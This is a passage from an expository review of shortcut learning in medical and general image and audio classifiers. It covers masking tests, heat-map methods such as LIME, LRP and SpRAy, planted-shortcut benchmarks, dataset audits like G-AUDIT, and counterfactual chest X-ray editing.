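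Networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left. This doesn't show that they had ignored the lungs, because two lungs on a black background look unlike anything in the training data, while an X-ray with the lungs removed still looks mostly like an X-ray. For three of the conditions, the AUC was close to 0.5 or below it when the images showed only the lungs, cropped along their outline. It was substantially higher when the crop was a rectangle that included some of the surroundings. The surroundings may contain misleading cues or real signs of disease, or may simply make the picture more familiar, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores.

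Sourget and colleagues did the same for glaucoma, using 1,345 photographs of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye, and at first the model seemed to rely on it too. The AUC was 0.68 for whole photographs, 0.58 with the disc removed, and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc removed. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78.

However, a mask cut along the edge of the disc shows how big the disc is, and size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The researchers tested this by enlarging the masks for only one group, either patients or healthy people. After the smallest enlargement, the network trained on discs alone separated the groups perfectly (AUC 1.0) by the size of the hole. When they showed the disc in a rectangle, which hides its outline, the AUC was 0.64, so the mask may also account for some of the 0.78.

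Masking parts of an image with rectangles doesn't reveal a misleading cue that lies inside the relevant region. For example, the chest tubes used to treat a collapsed lung run through the area that a "lungs only" image keeps. A network that relied on these tubes would do well on those images and badly once the lungs were hidden, just like a network that had learned to recognise the disease.

### Removing a suspected cue

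The tests on silent recordings described earlier are also input removal tests. Jouaiti and Ma added another by keeping only the first second of each recording. In their collection of interviews about depression, 84% of the first seconds contain no speech, and the others often contain the interviewer's voice. One set-up scored 0.74 on the first second, the silences and the full interviews alike.

That result is less damning than it seems, because 76% of the people in the collection were not depressed. If the test group had the same mix, a model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on this measure. Another of the set-ups scored 0.66 on the full interviews, so it had hardly learned anything from the speech. Its score of 0.67 on silence therefore shows little about shortcuts, since a removal test is informative only if the model works well before the removal.

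A different collection gave clearer evidence that silence carries information about the recording. Everyone in it stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to predict whether each recording was made at a clinic or a university. The best set-up scored 0.89 using silence alone.

They also tried to remove a cue. In the recordings of people with and without slurred speech, one model relied mostly on loudness, which depends partly on where the microphone stands. After they evened out the volume, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.83, and the most important features now described variation in the sound of the voice. These features may reflect real signs of the disorder or another recording quirk, and the test set, with only about three speakers, is too small to tell which.

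An image cropped to show only the evidence can still contain another cue. Several groups had reported that they could predict a person's sex from the texture of the iris. Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017), in *Gender-from-Iris or Gender-from-Mascara?*, suspected that make-up explained these results. Mascara makes eyelashes more visible, and software that cuts out the iris often leaves some lashes in the picture. When they took make-up into account and kept any person from appearing in both the training and test images, the iris predicted sex much less accurately than earlier work had suggested. Either precaution can lower accuracy, so mascara may not explain the whole drop.

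### Beer, beans and knees

Researchers can also test a method with a negative control, a prediction task that should be impossible. If the method seems to succeed anyway, its success on other tasks is weaker evidence than it appears. Asking a model about a missing image is a similar test, because the model has no image to base an answer on.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes a negative control by Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback. They trained models on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, which the researchers attribute to confounders such as differences between clinical sites and their X-ray equipment. If people near one site eat more refried beans, a model that can identify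 the site from an X-ray can use it to predict who eats them.

Beer drinking is an imperfect negative control. Men tend to drink more beer than women and also tend to have bigger knees, so an X-ray could carry some information about beer drinking regardless of the equipment used. The models could also predict the year an X-ray was taken, which is more naturally explained by how the clinic made the image. Both results show that a good score on held-back images from the same study proves little, though they don't prove that other surprising predictions are wrong. The evidence that models can predict race from chest X-rays is stronger because it held up at other hospitals.

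Schilling's team tried to remove the confounders but had little success. According to Hill, a model prevented from learning one of them will "instead learn another it previously ignored".

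## What heat maps find and what they miss

Blacking out the lungs or evening out the volume of a recording tests a cue that someone already suspects. A heat map marks the parts of the input that contributed most to the output, so a researcher can look for marked parts that shouldn't matter without first guessing what they are. Most heat map methods explain one prediction at a time, and they differ in how they measure contribution.

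### Hiding patches and fitting a formula

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), measures how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output by hiding some of the parts. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's scores from which patches are visible.

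Suppose a model gives a photograph a "wolf" score of 0.9. The score drops to 0.8 when the animal is greyed out, 0.2 when the snow is, and 0.1 when both are. All four scores fit a formula that starts at 0.1 and adds 0.7 if the snow is visible and 0.1 if the animal is. The heat map would therefore mark the snow.

A real picture has many more patches, and no simple formula fits every copy exactly. LIME chooses the formula $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

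$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is one of the copies, $f(z)$ is the model's score for it, and $z'$ is the list of patches it still shows. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original picture, because the formula only has to be accurate near it. LIME also limits how many patches the formula can use, so that people can read it.

For text, LIME hides words instead of patches. To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words the models had used. LIME found over 90% of those words on average.

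LIME also exposed a real fault in a collection of online discussion posts. A classifier trained on the collection told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but the words that LIME marked included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the original collection (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%).

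### Sharing out the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not hide anything. It starts from the model's score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the neurons (the network's small computing units) and finally among the pixels. Each neuron passes its share back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

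Here $R_j$ is the share that neuron $j$ received, and $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributed to that neuron.

For example, a tiny network might have three inputs: a copyright tag with the value 1, a horse's mane with the value 2 and grass with the value 1. Neuron A adds three times the tag to the mane and gets 5. Neuron B adds the mane to twice the grass and gets 4. The "horse" score is twice A plus half of B, or 10 + 2 = 12. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) therefore assigns 10 to A and 2 to B, then divides those shares among the inputs.

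| | From A's share | From B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tag** | 3/5 of 10 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Mane** | 2/5 of 10 = 4 | 2/4 of 2 = 1 | 5 |
| **Grass** | 0 | 2/4 of 2 = 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The shares always add up to the score, and here half of it comes from the tag. In a real network some contributions are negative, and the sum in the denominator can be close to zero. LRP therefore has several versions of the rule for different kinds of layer, and the person making the map has to choose among them.

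In this example, removing the tag would lower the score by exactly 6, because the network only adds things up. Most networks do more than that. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if it detects a tag, a mane or both. For a picture with both, LRP gives each a share of 0.5, but removing either one leaves the score at 1. The map correctly shows that the tag contributed, but not what would happen without it.

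Many other heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These can look quite different from LRP heat maps of the same network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on a network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network's best strategy was to dig a tunnel through the wall. LRP marked the ball and, later in training, the tunnel, while the gradient marked the area around the ball but never the tunnel.

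### The tag on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older method called Fisher vectors, which summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately. For the neural network, the heat maps marked the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, some of them marked the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source.

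About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which distinguished them from the other pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

A bright corner on a heat map doesn't prove that the classifier depends on the tag, as the network with the capped score shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's decision became much weaker, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Pfungst's trial with 3 and 4 worked the same way.

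LRP also revealed an odd strategy that did not come from a flawed dataset. In a pinball video game, the heat maps of a very successful network did not highlight the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw the network nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch, never nudging hard enough to incur a penalty. This scores well in the video game but would soon end the game on a real pinball machine, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the network is for.

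### Sorting the maps into groups

A person has to inspect these maps, and checking only a few can miss a misleading cue. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, a person who checks ten at random has an 11% chance of seeing no tagged pictures. If only 1% have a tag, the chance is 90%.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed in the same paper, sorts the maps by computer first. It makes a heat map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and calculates how similar each pair is. A common measure of the similarity between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

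$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity between two maps is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls as the maps differ more. SpRAy treats the maps as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar maps, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links to the rest. The calculation produces numbers called eigenvalues. If the network has four nearly separate groups, for example, the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

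SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other riding equipment.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that had ignored the horse tag. This network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others to make them square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, because the edges of those pictures were mostly sky, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed considerably. The padding wasn't in the original photographs, so checking them wouldn't have revealed the shortcut.

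### Models trained without labels

Developers now often start from a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of images without labels for any particular task. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. Developers train a small classifier on those numbers. If the original model relies on the wrong features, every classifier built on it may have the same fault.

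Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults with an extension of LRP. For two images that the model treats as similar, the method shows which pairs of patches, one from each image, account for the similarity.

One COVID-19 classifier was built on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. All the X-rays of infected patients came from one collection, while those of uninfected patients came partly from that collection and partly from the NIH. The classifier was 88.6% accurate, with infected and uninfected patients weighted equally. It correctly cleared all 45 uninfected NIH patients in the test but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 from the other collection. The heat maps suggested that PubMedCLIP treated X-rays of infected patients as similar because they had similar writing on them. That collection's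 X-rays of uninfected patients presumably often had such writing too, which would explain the errors. Breaking down the results by collection also reveals the problem, but unlike the heat maps, it requires knowing where each image came from.

General-purpose models had similar flaws. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP recognised types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers pasted the logo onto every picture. They then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. This is good evidence that the heat map had correctly identified the logo as the cause.

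For pictures of fish, the maps marked the people and largely ignored the fish. The researchers then tested classifiers only on pictures that included people, with the types of fish balanced. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for a classifier built on BarlowTwins, a model that learns by matching different crops of the same picture. Accuracy also fell by two points for an ordinary network trained with labels, so these pictures may be a little harder, but that explains only part of the 7.5-point drop for the BarlowTwins classifier.

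Kauffmann and colleagues trace these habits to the training methods more than to the data. During training, text in a picture often helps a model match the picture to its caption, and a person in the middle is usually enough to match two crops of the same picture. If they are right, collecting more images of the same kind won't help much.

In their last example, a simple model inspected factory products by comparing photographs of them with photographs of flawless ones and flagging those that differed. An ordinary heat map was mostly reassuring because it marked the defects, though it also marked some of the background. The researchers then measured how much coarse and fine detail each contributed to the model's output, and found that the model relied heavily on very fine grain. When they shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths out this grain, the share of defects that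 the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the photographs from the start nearly eliminated the problem.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

In all these cases, researchers looked at heat maps and found something, so the cases don't show how often people look and miss a shortcut. To measure this, researchers plant a shortcut themselves so that they know what a good method should find.

Ribeiro's classifier for wolves and huskies was an early test of this kind. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

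Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course, saw ten predictions by a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

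| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the classifier** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Mentioned snow or the background** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy. Snow is a big, familiar part of a picture, both mistakes clearly suggested it, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before seeing any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without explanations, and some people would probably have thought of snow the second time anyway.

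Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added a cough at a random point to every "happy" recording in a set of emotional speech. A model trained on the original recordings recognised happy speech with an AUC of 0.761. With the coughs, the AUC rose to 0.943, so the spoiled data appeared to produce a much better model.

To explain a prediction, the researchers cut the recording into pieces a tenth of a second long, silenced various pieces in about 3,000 copies, and used the resulting scores to estimate how much each piece mattered. This method is similar to LIME but uses a more flexible formula. Pieces with a cough usually ranked above the others, with an AUC of 0.92. A developer who played back the highest-ranked pieces would hear a lot of coughing and would probably realize that the model relied on it.

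For one recording, the researchers also made a map for the model trained without planted coughs. The map mainly marked the word "great", but it also gave the cough some importance. Bolaños and colleagues find this reasonable, since an unfamiliar noise may well affect the score. A map can therefore mark a cough correctly even when the model hasn't learned to treat coughing as a sign of happiness.

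Researchers can plant a subtler cue in text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a test with two made-up words, "zeroa" and "onea", inserted into some of the film reviews used to train a model. Where both words appeared, their order determined whether the review counted as positive or negative. The model learned this rule perfectly. The researchers then measured what share of each method's top-ranked words were the planted ones.

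| Method | Share of top-ranked words that were planted |
|---|---|
| **Gradient (size only)** | 1.00 |
| **LIME** | 0.78 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 0.71 |
| **Gradient × input** | 0.31 |

The best and worst methods start from the same gradient and differ only in how they turn it into a score for each word. Filippova and Ebert warn that a method that works well for one model may fail for another. Even the perfect score means only that the method found the two words, since a ranking of words cannot show that their order mattered.

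When nobody has planted a cue, researchers often judge a heat map by removing the parts of the input it marks as important and measuring how far the model's score falls. Bolaños and colleagues compared this measure with known locations of drum sounds. The heat-map method that did best on this measure was the worst at finding the drums. This makes it hard to choose a method for a new model, where nobody knows the right answer.

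### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report the most discouraging results in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag.

They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many the model then moved to the class with the cue. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of the pictures moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every cue.

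They then compared the two kinds of model in three situations. In the easiest, the user suspects the cue and makes heat maps for pictures that contain it. The maps marked the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.

A user in the engineer's situation has only pictures without the cue, so a spurious model's maps would raise suspicion only if they looked different from a normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods could not conclusively detect the problem this way. This is unsurprising when the cue is a tag, because a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture.

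The third comparison tested for false alarms. When the researchers showed a normal model a picture with the cue, the heat maps could make it look as though the model relied on the cue when it didn't. A user could therefore reject a sound model.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Some got no explanation, some got heat maps, and some saw the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. Others saw the results of a concept test, which measures how strongly a model responds to something the user has named, such as stripes. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible misleading cues. Without a warning, none of the explanations helped people detect the problem. With a warning, only the concept test helped, and only for cues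 that people could see.

These results conflict less with the husky study and the horse tag than they seem to. Ribeiro's students saw pictures with the snow in them, and Lapuschkin's team had the original data, in which a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Anyone who makes heat maps for the training data will see pictures that contain the cue, even if they don't suspect it. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't do this. The methods also differ, and Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of gradient-based heat map but not LIME or LRP.

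*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all. It proposes a single measure for comparing every type of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had to judge heat maps by visual similarity and the other types by a statistical test. A better measure could well reveal differences that theirs missed. However, a measure that separates spurious models from normal ones doesn't show that a person looking at the explanations would notice anything, and the study with 200 people suggests that most wouldn't.

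### When the misleading cases are rare

SpRAy might help here, since it searches for groups of maps without anyone naming a cue. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender tested it under hard conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They mainly wanted to correct models, but most correction methods require knowing which pictures contain the misleading cue. Researchers rarely know this, so SpRAy was supposed to identify those pictures.

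The experiments used five sets of pictures, each with two classes and one misleading cue. Four of the sets were cut to 1,000 pictures each, and in one version the cue was made to match the class in 98% of them. That left ten exceptions in each class, eight for training and two for choosing the best settings. The fifth set, of ovarian follicles from a real laboratory task, already had a strong misleading cue, the size of the follicle.

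This table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, so a model that relies only on the cue would score about 50%. The correction shown is the one that did best overall. The last column shows what share of the pictures SpRAy identified as exceptions really were exceptions, for each class.

| Task | Misleading cue | Before correction | After correction | SpRAy's exceptions that were right |
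|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dark or bright square** | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 100%, 82% |
| **Smiling or not** | Strength of a watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% | 20%, 58% |
| **Blond or not** | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | No usable groups |
| **Cancer in tissue** | Colour cast from the hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | No usable group, 73% |
| **Follicle's stage of growth** | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 83.9% | 76%, 63% |

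SpRAy worked well only for the squares. Its poor result for the watermark surprised Delzer and Bender, because it had easily found a similar tag in the horse images. But the horse tag was either present or absent, while every portrait had a watermark that varied only in strength. The portraits also had far fewer exceptions to find.

Automatic grouping almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the groups by hand on a plot of the results. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have done the same.

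Some of the failures were arguably discoveries of cues that nobody had planted. In the tissue images, SpRAy singled out a few with a black bar across them, which occurred in only one class. In the portraits, it often grouped people by background colour instead of by sex. The models may have used these cues, though Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this. A developer would probably have wanted to know about them.

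The most successful correction was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of the pictures to the training data. It came first in six of the nine versions of the data. It doesn't need groups from SpRAy, but it needs a teacher to label the copies. The teacher here was a model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert who makes few mistakes. Bender also helped to develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

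The corrections that needed groups mostly did worse with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones. For the follicles, one correction scored 79.8% with the true groups but 68.8% with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. However, the settings were chosen using as few as two exceptions per class, so many of these scores could have been quite different by chance.

### Where a model looks and what it uses

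Heat maps helped researchers find the horse tag, the blue borders, the header words in the discussion posts and, in the study by DeGrave and colleagues, the writing on the COVID-19 X-rays. Each cue was in a particular place, and a person could see or read it once the map had marked it.

Other cues have no particular place in the image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that heat maps can miss a model's reliance on the size or position of an object or on the colours of the whole picture, and that they can't mark something that is absent. The paper is arguing for a rival method, but Ribeiro and colleagues conceded part of the objection when they introduced LIME. If a model calls every brownish photograph "retro", no choice of patches explains the answer, because every patch is brownish. Heat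 maps are also unlikely to settle how networks recognise race from chest X-rays, because nearly every part of the image contains some of the information.

A suspicious heat map is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, but a reassuring one is weak evidence that a model is sound. The factory model failed when the photographs got better, even though its heat map had mostly marked real defects.

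Medical researchers have other methods besides heat maps. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. They divide the detection methods into those that examine the model, such as heat maps, those that examine the data, such as comparing X-ray collections for differences in sharpness, and those that look at uncertainty and bias. But they found that most machine learning studies in medical imaging do not report or test for shortcuts at all. In such studies, even a flawed check could catch an obvious tag, as long as nobody takes a clean heat map as proof that the model uses no shortcuts.

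The hardest cases are when the right and wrong features are in the same place. A follicle's stage of growth depends on its layers of cells, but follicles with more layers also tend to be larger. A heat map would highlight the follicle whether the network counted layers or measured size, and a biologist would probably approve of it either way. To find out which feature the network uses, someone has to change the follicle's size without changing its layers.

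## Searching datasets and editing images for suspect cues

Someone first has to suspect that a model relies on a follicle's size. Testing this requires software that can realistically change the size in an image without changing the follicle's layers. An audit helps with the first step by going through the information recorded with each image and ranking the attributes that a model could misuse. An image editor helps with the second by making counterfactual images, which differ from the originals in one respect.

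### Scoring recorded attributes

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present G-AUDIT, an audit developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the right answer, and detectability measures how well a network can read the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high:

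$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) \qquad\qquad \text{detectability} = H(A) - H(A \mid \hat{A})$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer, $A$ is the attribute, and $\hat{A}$ is a network's guess at the attribute from the input alone. $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability $p$, it is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This equals 1 for a fair coin and 0 when the answer is certain. $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the attribute is known.

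Suppose a collection has photographs of 500 skin cancers and 500 harmless moles. Doctors often laid a ruler beside a mole that worried them, and the clinic that saw most of the cancers had a better camera. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Attribute | Cancers with it | Harmless moles with it | Utility | Network's guesses that are right | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruler in the picture** | 400 | 100 | 0.28 | 95% | 0.71 |
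| **High-quality camera** | 300 | 200 | 0.03 | 90% | 0.53 |
| **Family history of skin cancer** | 350 | 150 | 0.12 | 50% | 0 |

Without other information, the chance of cancer is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The chance is 80% with a ruler in the picture and 20% without one. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72, so the ruler's utility is 0.28. Family history is more informative about the diagnosis than the camera is, but a model that receives only the photograph can't use it. The ruler is the main worry because a model that relied on it would be reproducing the doctors' suspicions and would fail on photographs people took at home.

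The zero for family history holds only if the network can't recognise cancer. If it can, it could guess "yes" for every cancer and "no" for every harmless mole, and be right 70% of the time without any trace of family history in the picture. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train one network on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones. But each network can still learn which answer is more common in its own group, so some of this effect may remain when the researchers pool the guesses.

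### Camera traces in skin photographs

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. The riskiest attributes were the year and the photograph's original height and width, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. Height and width have nothing to do with cancer, but they depend on the camera and so may indicate which clinic took the photograph. The researchers had resized and cropped every photograph to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have inferred the original dimensions from other traces in the picture.

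Age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was easier to detect (0.42), but its utility was zero to three decimal places. Using skin colour alone as a shortcut would therefore not improve a model's predictions in these data, though the model could still be less accurate for skin colours with few photographs.

In the invented example, a cue with a utility of only 0.05 would match the diagnosis about 63% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the published scores are also adjusted for chance. To estimate how much harm such a cue could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the photographs and varied how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained models on these photographs and tested them on others where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. For a mark with about the same utility as the year or the height, the AUC was roughly 0.2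 lower than on photographs where the mark still helped. The drop would probably be smaller in real clinics, because few would reverse a cue completely.

G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, easily detected attributes included ventilator use and a missing temperature reading. As with the asthma rule, such cues may reflect staff decisions as well as the patient's condition.

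High scores don't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. An irregular border is a real sign of cancer, yet it would probably also score high on both measures if someone had recorded it for each mole. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether an attribute is a shortcut.

A more serious problem is that the audit covers only recorded attributes. It didn't include rulers, although *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the visible objects that medical models have relied on. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would automatically catch cues such as watermarks and chest drains, which researchers had found by looking through images. It would do so only if the records note which images have a watermark or a drain, and usually nobody notes this until they suspect it matters. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found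 almost invisible marks, but its developers had planted them. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it would miss two cues that reveal the answer only in combination.

### Many tests of one model

A high-risk attribute is one a model could use, but a particular model may not have learned it. Cajas and colleagues built ShortKit-ML to examine trained models. It checks embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network turns images, for signs of information about an attribute, such as the patient's sex, that the diagnosis doesn't explain. It includes more than 20 existing tests, and the researchers compared 13 of them.

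The researchers first ran 12 of the tests on made-up embeddings. When the embeddings contained no information about the attribute, three of the tests still reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven tests to agree eliminated these false alarms, but it would also have missed a weak signal that the researchers planted, which only five tests detected. Seven or eight tests detected the stronger signals.

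On real chest X-rays from Stanford, six to eight of the 13 tests indicated that the embeddings contained the patient's sex, depending on the network. Without the three unreliable tests, this fell to three to five out of ten. For race, it was three or four out of ten at Stanford and two out of ten in Boston. These counts are modest, and it isn't obvious how many positive results should be convincing, since the tests are not equally good and some check for similar things. One common test, which predicts the attribute from a simple weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, found sex but missed race. Other tests indicated race in the same embeddings, so an audit that used only the simple test could have wrongly concluded that they didn't contain it.

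ShortKit-ML needs recorded attributes too. Cajas and colleagues also concede that a network can contain information without using it for its diagnoses, as Glocker and colleagues argued about race.

### Adding a disease to a healthy chest

*RoentMod* describes an editor that adds signs of a disease to a real chest X-ray. It uses an image generator that others had trained on X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. The editor mixes random noise into the X-ray, then removes it in steps, guided by a written request such as "right upper lobe mass". With the right amount of noise, the image changes to match the request while the patient's anatomy stays recognisable.

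Two readers trained in radiology checked 800 edited images without knowing what the researchers had requested. They judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they saw the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which the readers saw in only 76% and 70% of the images.

The researchers then ran four existing models on X-rays of patients with no recorded disease, before and after editing a disease into each image. They converted each score to a percentile, its rank among the model's scores for the whole collection. In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for others. In Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the typical patient's rank for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, the ranks for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points when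 a different disease was added.

People in hospital often have several diseases at once, so a model trained on their records can learn to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease. This is the same kind of confusion as that between BRAF mutations and MSI in tumours. The confusion may improve the model's score on patients from the same hospitals, but the model gives a poor answer to a doctor who wants to know which disease a patient has.

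Some of the increases may have been correct, though. When the editor added a disease other than an enlarged heart, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added oedema and in 35% to 50% of the others. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart may therefore have been responding to one in the image. Unintended additions like this can't explain why adding oedema also changed the scores for hernia, because oedema and hernia are medically unrelated and the editor seldom added unrelated diseases.

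The researchers acknowledge that the editor may also leave traces that people can't see. The readers' approval is only limited evidence against this, since networks can recognise a patient's race in X-rays when radiologists can't. The study compared edited X-rays with untouched originals. It would have been better to compare them with copies that had been through the editor without gaining a disease, because both would then contain any trace of the editing. But a trace common to all edited images wouldn't explain why some added diseases had much larger effects than others, so the models probably did confuse diseases to some extent.

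### Training on edited images

The researchers also trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 artificial ones, which they made by generating images of healthy chests and adding diseases with the editor. This table compares the new model's AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real NIH images. The last two columns are for patients at a hospital in Alicante, Spain, which supplied no training data.

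| Disease | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | Alicante, real images only | Alicante, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enlarged heart** | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| **Pulmonary oedema** | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| **Fluid around the lungs** | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| **Pneumonia** | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| **Hernia** | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| **Lung mass** | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

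Except for hernia, the gains in Alicante were much smaller than those on the NIH images, and they may not all come from avoiding shortcuts. The image generator was trained on X-rays from Boston, so the new model indirectly got information from a second hospital. Ark+, which was trained on far more real X-rays, did better than the new model in Alicante on every disease except hernia.

When the researchers repeated the test with added diseases, the new model confused the diseases much less. But it now tended to underestimate other diseases once it had found one, because each edited image had only one requested disease. The researchers suggest adding several diseases to the same image.

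Adding altered pictures to the training data was also the most successful correction in Delzer and Bender's comparison. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used this method against a shortcut they had planted, so they knew what the models could be relying on. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are often too ill to stand, so the view, or direction of the X-ray, can help predict fluid, just as it can help predict race. The researchers exaggerated the link between view and fluid to ten different degrees, trained a model to detect fluid at each degree, and then used an image editor to change only the view.

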